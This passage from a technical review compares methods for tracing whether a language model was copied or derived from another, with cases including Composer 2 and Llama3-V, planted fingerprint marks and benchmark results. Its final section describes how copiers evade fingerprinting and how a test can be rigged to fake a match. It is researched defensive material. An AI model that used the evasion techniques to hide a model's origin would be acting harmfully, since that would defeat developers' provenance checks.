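The test of whether a mark worked was weak. For each mark, the researchers collected 100 replies to the secret prompt and 100 to a prompt that asked for the fingerprint without the secret. They counted the mark as successful if the two sets differed significantly in their similarity to the intended reply. Suppose average similarity rises from 0.10 to 0.15, with a standard deviation of 0.15 in each set. The difference is 2.4 standard errors, so the mark passes even though the model may never give the intended reply. An unmarked model could also pass if the two prompts drew different kinds of answer, and the paper doesn't report how often this happens.

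Adding the marks also lowered scores on OpenBookQA, a science exam, for 14 of the 15 models, by 2.4 points on average. This drop does not show in the paper's overall averages because scores on a reading test rose by as much as 21 points.

Customers could also work together to remove the marks. If two customers subtracted one copy from the other, the shared base weights would cancel and leave only the difference between their marks. Averaging the copies would halve the strength of each mark.

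### Planting a habit instead of a password

An operator can block or reword a strange-looking prompt. When Sun and colleagues paraphrased every prompt before it reached the model, they could no longer detect the mark from Instructional Fingerprinting in any of three models. Their own method, PROSE, avoids secret prompts. It teaches the model to use particular sentence structures at the end of its answers about one subject, such as school mathematics.

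PROSE describes these structures using Abstract Meaning Representation, a diagram of how the ideas in a sentence relate, which can stay the same when the wording changes. The developer writes a private set of diagrams and has another model write mathematics answers whose last sentence fits one of them. It discards answers that don't fit well enough, then fine-tunes the model on an equal mix of the remaining answers and ordinary ones.

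To test a suspect, the developer asks 100 new mathematics questions and counts how many conclusions fit a diagram. Unmarked models may sometimes produce these structures by chance. Sun and colleagues estimated that this happens at most 2.95% of the time, and chose a threshold meant to keep the false-alarm rate at or below one in 1,000:

100 × 0.0295 + √((100 / 2) × ln 1,000) = 21.5

They rounded this up to 22. The three marked models scored 98, 100 and 96, well above that threshold, but the stated false-alarm rate holds only if the 2.95% limit applies to other unmarked models. A mathematics model that naturally often used the same structures could exceed the threshold.

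Sun and colleagues compared PROSE with five other planted marks. The table shows how many tests detected each mark after different changes. The fine-tuning tests used one model and four datasets, and the other tests used three models.

| Mark | What the developer plants | System prompts | 4-bit quantization | Half the weights pruned | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructional Fingerprinting | Secret prompts and a reply | 11 of 12 | 2 of 3 | 0 of 6 | 3 of 4 |
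| Chain & Hash | Secret prompts with replies chosen by a hash | 12 of 12 | 3 of 3 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 4 |
| Scalable Fingerprinting | 1,024 prompts with improbable replies | 1 of 12 | 1 of 3 | 0 of 6 | 0 of 4 |
| CTCC | A reply triggered by how several messages relate | 12 of 12 | 3 of 3 | 2 of 6 | 4 of 4 |
| SCW | A bias in word choice on mathematics questions | 9 of 12 | 3 of 3 | 5 of 6 | 1 of 4 |
| PROSE | Sentence structures in mathematics answers | 12 of 12 | 3 of 3 | 6 of 6 | 4 of 4 |

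The comparison may be unfair to some of the older methods. Sun and colleagues planted every mark with low-rank adapters, and Xu and colleagues had already found that marks planted this way are easier to erase. PROSE's developers also had to choose a detection threshold for CTCC, because the original paper didn't set one.

PROSE was the only mark that passed to a student model through distillation. The student trained on 1,000 of the marked model's answers. When only 50 of them were about mathematics, 57 of the student's 100 test answers had the planted structures, far above the threshold.

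This helps developers detect distillation, but it makes a match harder to interpret. A model with the PROSE mark might have inherited the marked model's weights or only learned from its answers. The secret-reply marks did not pass to the student in this experiment, so finding one would be stronger evidence of inherited weights.

### Composer 2: a name in the network traffic

Many real cases depend on clues that nobody planted. On March 19, 2026, the American company Cursor released a programming model called Composer 2 without naming a base model. According to VentureBeat, a developer known as Fynn sent the Cursor application's network traffic through a program that could read it. Within hours of the launch, Fynn had found the name of the model that the application was requesting:

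accounts/anysphere/models/kimi-k2p5-rl-0317-s515-fast

Anysphere makes Cursor. The next part evidently refers to Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from Moonshot, and "rl" to reinforcement learning. "0317" is probably a date, two days before the launch.

A name like this doesn't prove which model is running, because engineers can leave an old name on a new model and anyone can fake a screenshot. But Cursor had no obvious reason to put a competitor's name in its own traffic, and other users could repeat the check until Cursor blocked it.

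Moonshot's head of pre-training publicly pointed out that the tokenizers of Composer 2 and Kimi K2.5 were similar and questioned whether Cursor was following the licence. Two other employees said Cursor didn't have permission. These posts later disappeared. On March 20, Moonshot's official Kimi account confirmed that Composer 2 was built on K2.5. In the post, which Willison (2026) reproduces, it called the arrangement an "authorized commercial partnership" through the hosting company Fireworks AI, so the two employees were apparently wrong about the permission.

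Cursor also confirmed the origin, and its co-founder Aman Sanger called the omission "a miss", according to The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026). The admission is the best evidence in the case because Cursor knew what it had trained and had a commercial reason to present the model as its own.

In a post quoted by Dataconomy, Cursor's Lee Robinson wrote that only about a quarter of the compute spent on the final model came from the base. If so, Cursor spent about three times as much compute as Moonshot had. The Decoder describes this as a quarter of the "pretraining", but Robinson's figure was for total compute. The figure also doesn't measure the share of weights that came from Kimi, since a model can inherit all its starting weights from a parent and then go through a much longer training run.

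Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes how Cursor modified those weights. Cursor first continued K2.5's pre-training on data made up mostly of code, then extended the length of text it could handle and fine-tuned it on programming tasks. It then used reinforcement learning to update all the weights. Cursor also added new layers, trained from scratch, that predict several tokens ahead to make the model run faster. Fynn had concluded from the name that Composer 2 was "just Kimi K2.5 with RL". The name correctly identified the base model but didn't reveal the continued pre-training.

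The licence for K2.5 allows commercial use but requires products with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue to display the name "Kimi K2.5" prominently. In November 2025, Cursor had announced annual revenue of more than $1 billion, which put it well above the revenue limit. But Cursor accessed the model through Fireworks, and Robinson said Cursor was following the licence through that partner. The terms between the companies aren't public, so outsiders can't tell whether Cursor still had to display the name.

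Cursor named the base model when it released the next version, listing Kimi K2.5 among the main features in *Composer 2.5 is now live!* In November 2026, Cursor told two US House committees that it would explore phasing out Chinese open-weight models because of geopolitical risk, according to *SpaceX-Owned Cursor Weighs Dropping the Chinese AI Models* (Faisal, 2026).

### Why a tokenizer match proves little

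An investigator can often identify a model's tokenizer without seeing its weights. Many services report how many tokens each request used, so she can send a few hundred unusual strings and compare the counts with those from known tokenizers. If every count matches, the service probably uses the same tokenizer or a very similar one.

A tokenizer is a separate file that anyone can reuse when training a new model. TinyLlama, for example, uses Llama 2's tokenizer and architecture, but its developers trained its weights from scratch. A developer might reuse a tokenizer because it handles a language well or to save work.

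A tokenizer match is stronger evidence of descent when fewer unrelated models use that tokenizer. Suppose one suspect in 100 is derived from a certain parent, and 95% of derived models keep the parent's tokenizer. If 10% of unrelated models also use it, a match raises the probability of descent from 1% to about 9%. If only 0.1% of unrelated models use it, the probability rises to about 91%. A match with a tokenizer that only Moonshot used would therefore be much stronger evidence than a match with Llama's.

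A different tokenizer doesn't rule out descent either. Zhang and Goldstein gave a Qwen model a new tokenizer and could still match it to the original after further training.

### Llama3-V: a rare ability

In May 2024, two Stanford students and a collaborator released Llama3-V, a model that could interpret images, as their own work based on Meta's Llama 3. Users noticed that, apart from some renamed variables, its code and settings were almost the same as those of MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5, which researchers at Tsinghua University and the Chinese company ModelBest had released shortly before. The Llama3-V team replied that it had used only MiniCPM's tokenizer.

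The tokenizer match was consistent with either account, so MiniCPM's developers tested a more unusual feature. They had trained their model to read the Tsinghua bamboo slips, Chinese texts from around 300 BC written in an ancient script, using images they had scanned and labelled themselves and had not published. Llama3-V could also read the characters, and it made many of the same mistakes.

The Llama3-V team could not have used the unpublished images to teach its model this skill. The model could in principle have learned the skill from MiniCPM's answers to similar images, but it would have been a strange skill to distil into a general-purpose model. The shared ability and mistakes, together with the matching code and settings, made direct copying by far the best explanation. The two Stanford students apologised, and the team withdrew the model.

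An ability like this works as an accidental planted mark, but it is useful only if the training data stayed private and other developers had little reason to collect similar data. A developer who relies on it should also be able to prove that the data existed before the suspect model appeared.

### Model cards, hashes and signatures

Publishers can use a Hugging Face model card to name a model's base and specify whether the model is a fine-tune, an adapter, a merge or a quantized copy. This is the easiest evidence to check, but many publishers leave the entry blank. Nikolić and colleagues, for instance, had to infer some of the family relationships in their tests.

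Gaps in the records matter more when a model has a long family history. If four successive publishers each independently had an 80% chance of naming the parent model, the full chain would be documented only 41% of the time (0.8⁴). Even an honest and careful publisher can make a wrong entry. For example, pythia-2.8b-deduped probably contains a labelling error.

A cryptographic hash can show that a file hasn't changed. It turns the file into a short string that would almost certainly be different if even one weight changed. If the developer signs the hash with a private key, anyone who downloads the model can check that it is exactly the file the developer signed.

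Someone who copied a model can sign the copy, so a signature doesn't show where the weights came from. A hash doesn't help an investigator recognise a fine-tune either, because even the smallest change to the weights gives an unrelated hash. Developers can link a parent model to its child by signing a statement that contains both hashes and describes the training between them. The link is hard to alter later, but the reader still has to trust that the signer told the truth.

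Cisco's Model Provenance Kit checks some of these claims by comparing two models' metadata and weights. The metadata can quickly suggest a relationship, and the weights are much harder to falsify. But the kit requires both models' weights, so an outsider could not have used it to compare Composer 2 with Kimi K2.5.

### Proofs of serving and training

A provider can use cryptography to prove which model answered a request. It first publishes a hash of the model's weights, then sends each answer with a proof that a model with that hash produced it from the customer's prompt. A zero-knowledge proof can do this without revealing the weights. If a provider had to supply such a proof for every answer, it could not secretly send some requests to a cheaper model.

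Producing the proof takes far more computing power than producing the answer. A less demanding option is to run the model on a secure chip that signs a statement about which file it loaded, but then the customer has to trust the chip's manufacturer. Both methods show which model is running, but not whether the provider trained that model or copied it.

Proving a model's origin requires evidence from its training. The developer can record the random seed and the order of the data, and save checkpoints at regular intervals. An auditor can then repeat the training between two neighbouring checkpoints and check that the result matches the later one. The checkpoints and logs that Upstage presented for Solar Open are evidence of this kind.

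Suppose a developer has 1,000 checkpoint intervals and secretly switches to a copied model in one of them. An auditor who repeats 100 intervals chosen at random has only a 10% chance of including that one. The auditor would do better to look first for an unusually large jump in the weights between two checkpoints, which takes little compute to measure, and repeat that interval. The auditor also has to allow for an inexact match, because rounding differs slightly between computers.

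### What EU rules ask of companies that modify models

The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to document them for regulators, give information to companies that build on them, and publish a summary of their training data. The European Commission's template for this summary has a place for the provider to name any earlier general-purpose model that the new one modifies. Providers that release their models under a free and open-source licence are exempt from some of the documentation duties, unless the models are among those with the greatest risks. They must still publish the summary.

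A company that modifies someone else's model takes on these duties only above the one-third compute threshold, and then has to document only its own changes. By Robinson's estimate, Cursor used about three times the compute that went into Kimi K2.5, or nine times the threshold. If Cursor offers Composer 2 in the EU, it should therefore count as the provider of a new model and have to name the base model in its public summary.

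Most derived models fall far below this threshold. Vicuna's fine-tuning used 370 million tokens, about 0.02% of the number used to train Llama 2. A company that made a similar model today would not have to document the model's origin under these rules. Above the threshold, regulators can ask for the documentation, but they rely largely on the company's account of which model it started from and how much compute it used.

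## How the methods compare on the same modified models

Most of the error rates given so far come from the methods' own developers, who all tested on different models. Shao and colleagues built a shared test set, LeaFBench, and ran eight methods on it.

### LeaFBench

LeaFBench uses seven base models with 1.1 to 14 billion parameters: two sizes of Qwen2.5, Llama-2-7B, Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B, Gemma-2-2B and TinyLlama. It covers 13 kinds of modification, six of which change the weights: instruction tuning, other fine-tuning, low-rank adapters, quantization, merging and distillation. The other seven leave the weights unchanged: three types of system prompt, different sampling settings, retrieval and two simple ways of disguising the model.

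This gives 149 instances, of which 65 have their own weights. The other 84 are the seven instruction-tuned models running in different set-ups. Thirteen pre-trained or instruction-tuned models are the possible parents, and each method compares every possible parent with every instance, for a total of 13 × 149 = 1,937 pairs.

| Method | What it compares | AUC | Related pairs caught at a 1% false-alarm rate |
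|---|---|---|---|
| Standard-deviation fingerprint | Weights | 0.995 | 99.2% |
| HuRef | Weights | 0.994 | 94.3% |
| REEF | Activations | 0.896 | 63.4% |
| TensorGuard, improved | Gradients | 0.798 | 37.4% |
| TRAP | Answers | 0.712 | 22.7% |
| Model equality testing | Answers | 0.654 | 35.6% |
| LLMmap | Answers | 0.632 | 25.3% |
| Sentence embeddings | Answers | 0.581 | 28.2% |

The last method is a simple baseline that Shao and colleagues added. It converts each model's answers into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, then compares the two models' averages.

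TRAP has the best AUC of the four answer-based methods but catches the fewest related pairs at a 1% false-alarm rate. AUC covers every threshold, including ones that would flag half of all unrelated models, so the last column is more useful to someone considering an accusation.

Some of the methods were at a disadvantage. Model equality testing is meant to detect any change to a service, so it's not surprising that it does poorly at recognising modified descendants. Shao and colleagues also shortened TRAP's search to 100 steps, which they considered enough. Even so, TRAP took about three hours on four models, while the standard-deviation fingerprint took 44 seconds.

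The weight-based methods had an advantage because 84 of the instances have the same weights as one of the parents. *SELF* (Zhang and Zheng, 2025) reran the comparison on only the 65 instances whose weights differ from the parents'. HuRef then identified 88.8% of related pairs, down from 94.3%, while REEF barely changed, at 62.7%. SELF's fingerprint, which also uses attention weights, identified 97.9%.

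HuRef and the standard-deviation fingerprint separated related from unrelated models perfectly for every parent except TinyLlama. According to *SELF*, one model labelled as a TinyLlama derivative is a merge that contains little of TinyLlama, and HuRef, REEF and SELF all failed to link it to TinyLlama. The label may be as much at fault as the methods, since a model that inherits very little from a parent arguably isn't derived from it.

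### Changed weights and changed prompts

The next table shows the AUC for different modifications. The first column of results is for models that were only instruction-tuned. Dashes mark modifications that don't affect a method with access to the weights.

| Method | None | General system prompt | Retrieval | Quantization | Merging | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard-deviation fingerprint | 1.000 | – | – | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.981 |
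| HuRef | 1.000 | – | – | 1.000 | 0.985 | 0.984 |
| REEF | 0.991 | – | – | 0.851 | 0.936 | 0.843 |
| TRAP | 0.757 | 0.728 | 0.697 | 0.743 | 0.670 | 0.619 |
| Model equality testing | 0.725 | 0.659 | 0.699 | 0.589 | 0.568 | 0.505 |
| LLMmap | 0.682 | 0.650 | 0.696 | 0.551 | 0.579 | 0.535 |

For the answer-based methods, a system prompt lowers the AUC by 0.03 to 0.07, while fine-tuning lowers it by 0.14 to 0.22. A system prompt changes the model's input, but the parent's weights still process it, so a well-chosen question can get much the same answer under many prompts. An investigator can also try to override the prompt. Fine-tuning changes the weights behind every answer, which the investigator can't undo. Developers also use it to change how the model phrases replies and refusals, and LLMmap relies heavily on that phrasing.

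Small differences in the table don't mean much, since LeaFBench has only seven instances with retrieval and nine each for quantization and merging. TRAP is an exception to the pattern because retrieval, which changes the context around its string of tokens, hurts it more than quantization does.

The answer-based methods do poorly even on unmodified instruction-tuned models. Nearly half of these comparisons are with pre-trained parents, which the methods handle badly. TRAP's AUC was 0.776 to 0.889 for instruction-tuned parents but only 0.504 to 0.707 for pre-trained ones. For the pre-trained Gemma model, LLMmap's AUC was 0.257, so it usually ranked Gemma's relatives below unrelated models.

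Shao and colleagues suggest that pre-trained models are harder to recognise because they give more varied answers. *STEMMA* attributes the difficulty to chat formatting instead. Sending every model bare prompts raised the AUC of first-token agreement for pre-trained parents from 0.461 to 0.993, so formatting explains nearly all of that method's difficulty. It explains much less of the difficulty for LLMmap, whose AUC rose only from 0.480 to 0.577, possibly because LLMmap asks questions that a model that only continues text may not answer.

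### Why accuracy is misleading

Shao and colleagues also report accuracy, the share of all pairs that a method classifies correctly. LLMmap's accuracy is 84.4% and TRAP's is 82.0%.

But most pairs in LeaFBench are unrelated. If every pair from the same family counts as related, there are 279 related pairs and 1,658 unrelated ones. A "method" that always answered "no" would be right on

1,658 / 1,937 = 85.6%

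of them. It would beat both LLMmap and TRAP without catching a single derived model. Counting only true parent-to-child pairs as related would raise its score further.

Methods with the same accuracy can also perform very differently when few false alarms are allowed. REEF and model equality testing both have an accuracy of 89.2%, but at a 1% false-alarm rate REEF detects 63.4% of related pairs and model equality testing detects only 35.6%.

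### Searching a large collection

Suppose an investigator searches 10,000 public models, 100 of which derive from a particular parent model. She sets her threshold for a 1% false-alarm rate, so she wrongly flags about 99 of the 9,900 unrelated models whichever method she uses.

| | LLMmap | Standard-deviation fingerprint |
|---|---|---|
| Derived models found | 25 | 99 |
| Unrelated models accused | 99 | 99 |
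| Share of accusations that are right | 20% | 50% |

Even the best method on LeaFBench would be wrong for half the models it flagged. For nine in ten of its flags to be correct, it could wrongly flag only 11 models, a false-alarm rate of about 0.11%. LeaFBench is too small to measure a rate that low, since 0.11% of its unrelated pairs is about two pairs. Its pairs also come from only seven families, as Stemma's do.

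She can reduce the false accusations by running a second test on the 198 models she flagged. If that test also had a 1% false-alarm rate and its mistakes were independent of the first test's, only about one unrelated model would remain flagged. But whatever made an unrelated model look like the parent in the first test may do the same in the second. A different kind of test is therefore more useful than a similar one. For example, after a search based on answers, she could compare the order of the hidden units.

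### Newer methods on LeaFBench

Researchers have since tested more answer-based methods on LeaFBench.

*Reading Between the Lines* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduced ZeroPrint, which has an AUC of 0.720 and detects 36.6% of related pairs at a 1% false-alarm rate. The standard version uses 200 requests per model. Using more variants of each prompt raises the AUC to 0.778 but takes 600 requests.

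*SetPrint* (Han, Kang and colleagues, 2026) got almost the same AUC, 0.776, with only 200 requests, and detected 40.3% of related pairs. It takes the openings of four programming tasks and makes four misspelled versions of each by swapping neighbouring letters in five words. It measures how each misspelled version changes a model's answers, then subtracts that model's average change to isolate the effect of the particular misspellings. It then checks whether the same misspellings affect both models in the same way.

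Han and colleagues tested this last step by shuffling one model's changes so that SetPrint compared the effects of different misspellings. The AUC fell to 0.494, no better than guessing. Skipping the subtraction did less harm, but the share of related pairs caught fell to 33.3%.

They also tested LLM DNA, which represents each model by its answers and uses a trained classifier to compare models. Its AUC of 0.806 was higher than SetPrint's, but it caught only 29.2% of related pairs at a 1% false-alarm rate. In the search of 10,000 models, SetPrint would find about 40 of the 100 derived models and LLM DNA about 29, each with 99 false accusations.

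### Why scores from different test sets don't line up

Stemma, the method based on unusual multiple-choice mistakes, caught 87.8% of related pairs, more than twice as many as SetPrint. But Stemma's developers used their own set of 770 pairs, and nobody has published results for both methods on the same models. Two older methods have scores on both sets:

| Method | LeaFBench: AUC | LeaFBench: pairs caught | Stemma's set: AUC | Stemma's set: pairs caught |
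|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLMmap | 0.632 | 25.3% | 0.665 | 10.2% |
| ZeroPrint | 0.720 | 36.6% | 0.617 | 19.4% |
| SetPrint | 0.776 | 40.3% | – | – |
| Stemma | – | – | 0.967 | 87.8% |

Both older methods detected far fewer related pairs on Stemma's set, so Stemma's high score probably isn't due to an easy test. Stemma may well be the best of the answer-based methods, but the evidence so far comes from its own developers.

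The test sets differ in ways that could easily change a score. Over half of LeaFBench's instances are the same few models with different prompts or settings, while every suspect in Stemma's main set has its own weights. LeaFBench also compares each parent with itself, and Stemma's set does not. Scores also depend on how researchers run a rival method. LLMPrint caught at least 81% of derived models in its developers' tests, but the much-reduced version in the Stemma paper caught only 7.1%.

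Tang and colleagues ran weight-based methods on models from the same seven families as Stemma's. At a threshold of 0.5, HuRef caught 93.9% of related pairs with no false alarms, so Stemma comes close to HuRef while using only the suspect model's answers. But HuRef's detection rate would have been much lower on a set with more heavily retrained models. When Tang and colleagues compared Llama-2-7B with two such models, Code Llama and Llemma, HuRef gave similarities below 0.02, about the same as for unrelated models.

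The choice of threshold can also make results seem to conflict. REEF had an AUC of 0.896 on LeaFBench but flagged every unrelated pair in Tang and colleagues' test. Both results can be true because AUC measures how well a method ranks pairs, and a method can rank them well even when its usual threshold is far too low.

Perfect scores on small test sets are the hardest to interpret. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) reports an AUC of 1.0, with no false alarms, for a tool that samples a small part of a model's weights. The test set had 13 related pairs and 107 unrelated ones. Even if the 107 pairs were independent, a method with a true false-alarm rate of 2.8% would have a 5% chance of producing no false alarms on them. At that rate, it would wrongly flag about 270 models in the search of 10,000. Sensibly, the tool declares a match only when it estimates a probability of at least 90%, and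 it labels anything between 50% and 90% inconclusive.

*Model-intrinsic, Weight-level, and Training-free Spectral Fingerprinting for Large Language Models* (2026) has a similar problem. The paper's method and an adapted version of HuRef both score perfectly on its test set, so the set is too easy to show which is better at identifying derived models.

### Models from the same developer

Two models that the same company trained separately may share much of their data, design and training methods. This makes them a harder and more realistic test than two models from different companies, since an accused model is likely to resemble its supposed parent in some way.

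*TokenPrint* (Wu, Zhao and Chen, 2026) compared 32 models from nine families using a fingerprint based on which tokens a model favours.

| Relationship | Average similarity | After correcting for vocabulary |
|---|---|---|
| Trained separately on identical data | 0.48 | 0.35 |
| Fine-tunes of the same base | 0.39 | 0.33 |
| Same developer | 0.38 | 0.28 |
| No documented relationship | 0.22 | 0.17 |

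Before the correction, models from the same developer were almost as similar as fine-tunes of the same base. The correction separates these two groups a little, but models trained separately on identical data still score highest. A threshold low enough to detect most fine-tunes would also flag many models that don't share a base.

The fingerprint also had difficulty identifying exact parents. For five models that DeepSeek had trained on R1's answers, it always ranked the true base first or second, but the average rank of 1.8 means that the base came first only once.

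LeaFBench includes few separately trained models from the same company. It has two Qwen models and two Llama generations, while Stemma's set has three Qwen families. Both weight-based methods separated LeaFBench's two Qwen families perfectly, but neither test set includes two models of the same size and design that one company trained separately.

### Larger models

The largest models in LeaFBench and Stemma's set have 14 billion parameters, and TokenPrint's go up to 32 billion. Real disputes have involved much larger models, such as the 100-billion-parameter Solar Open. Tang and colleagues calculated how much storage their fingerprint would need for Kimi K2, which has about a trillion parameters, but didn't test it on Kimi K2's derivatives.

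Within LeaFBench, model size doesn't clearly affect the results. TinyLlama is the smallest model and the hardest for the weight-based methods, but the mislabelled or barely related merge may account for much of that. REEF did worst on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 but scored perfectly on Mistral, which is about the same size.

Architecture may matter more than size. All seven of LeaFBench's base models are dense, while Solar Open and Huawei's Pangu Pro MoE are mixtures of experts. The accusation against Huawei was based on the same standard-deviation fingerprint that ranks first on LeaFBench. That ranking shows the fingerprint can separate ordinary derivatives from a few unrelated dense models, but it gives little evidence of how often an unrelated mixture of experts would match a dense model by chance.

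### Deliberate concealment

Nearly all these scores are for models whose developers weren't trying to hide the models' origins. LeaFBench tests two mild disguises, one in which a small model rewrites each prompt before it reaches the suspect model and one in which software adds random noise to the suspect model's token scores. With these disguises, TRAP's AUC was 0.767, slightly higher than for unmodified models. That is odd for a method that needs an exact string of tokens, so the rewriting may often have left the string intact.

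Someone who knows how an investigator will test a model can do more to hide its origin. According to Shao and colleagues, Nasery and colleagues identified general weaknesses in answer-based methods, such as unnatural prompts and checks for an exact reply, and found that a determined copier could evade these methods with little loss in the model's usefulness. Stemma's developers didn't test this kind of evasion, so its 87.8% figure applies only to suspect models that nobody has altered to evade it.

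A model's origin is harder to hide from methods that can access its weights. When Tang and colleagues rearranged the weights of two models in three ways at once, plain cosine similarity fell below 0.1, but the HuRef, REEF, AttnDiff and TrFP scores all stayed above 0.99. Training a copy to look different also makes it perform worse. *SELF* describes an attempt to train Llama-2-7B away from its own fingerprint, after which the copy was much worse at predicting text and still easily recognisable.

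Developers ran most of these tests on their own methods, and a later attacker may find something they didn't try. HuRef withstood the rearrangements its developers anticipated, but Zhu and colleagues defeated it with a different one. Combining several kinds of evidence offers some protection. Bin Adil and Aamir's tool reports each kind separately, because a model is suspicious if it fails a direct comparison of weights but matches on features that survive rearrangement.

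A dishonest accuser can also manipulate a test to create a false match. *SELF* demonstrates this against HuRef, whose result depends on the tokens chosen for the comparison. The parties can prevent this by agreeing on the inputs, or having a neutral tester choose them, before anyone compares the models.
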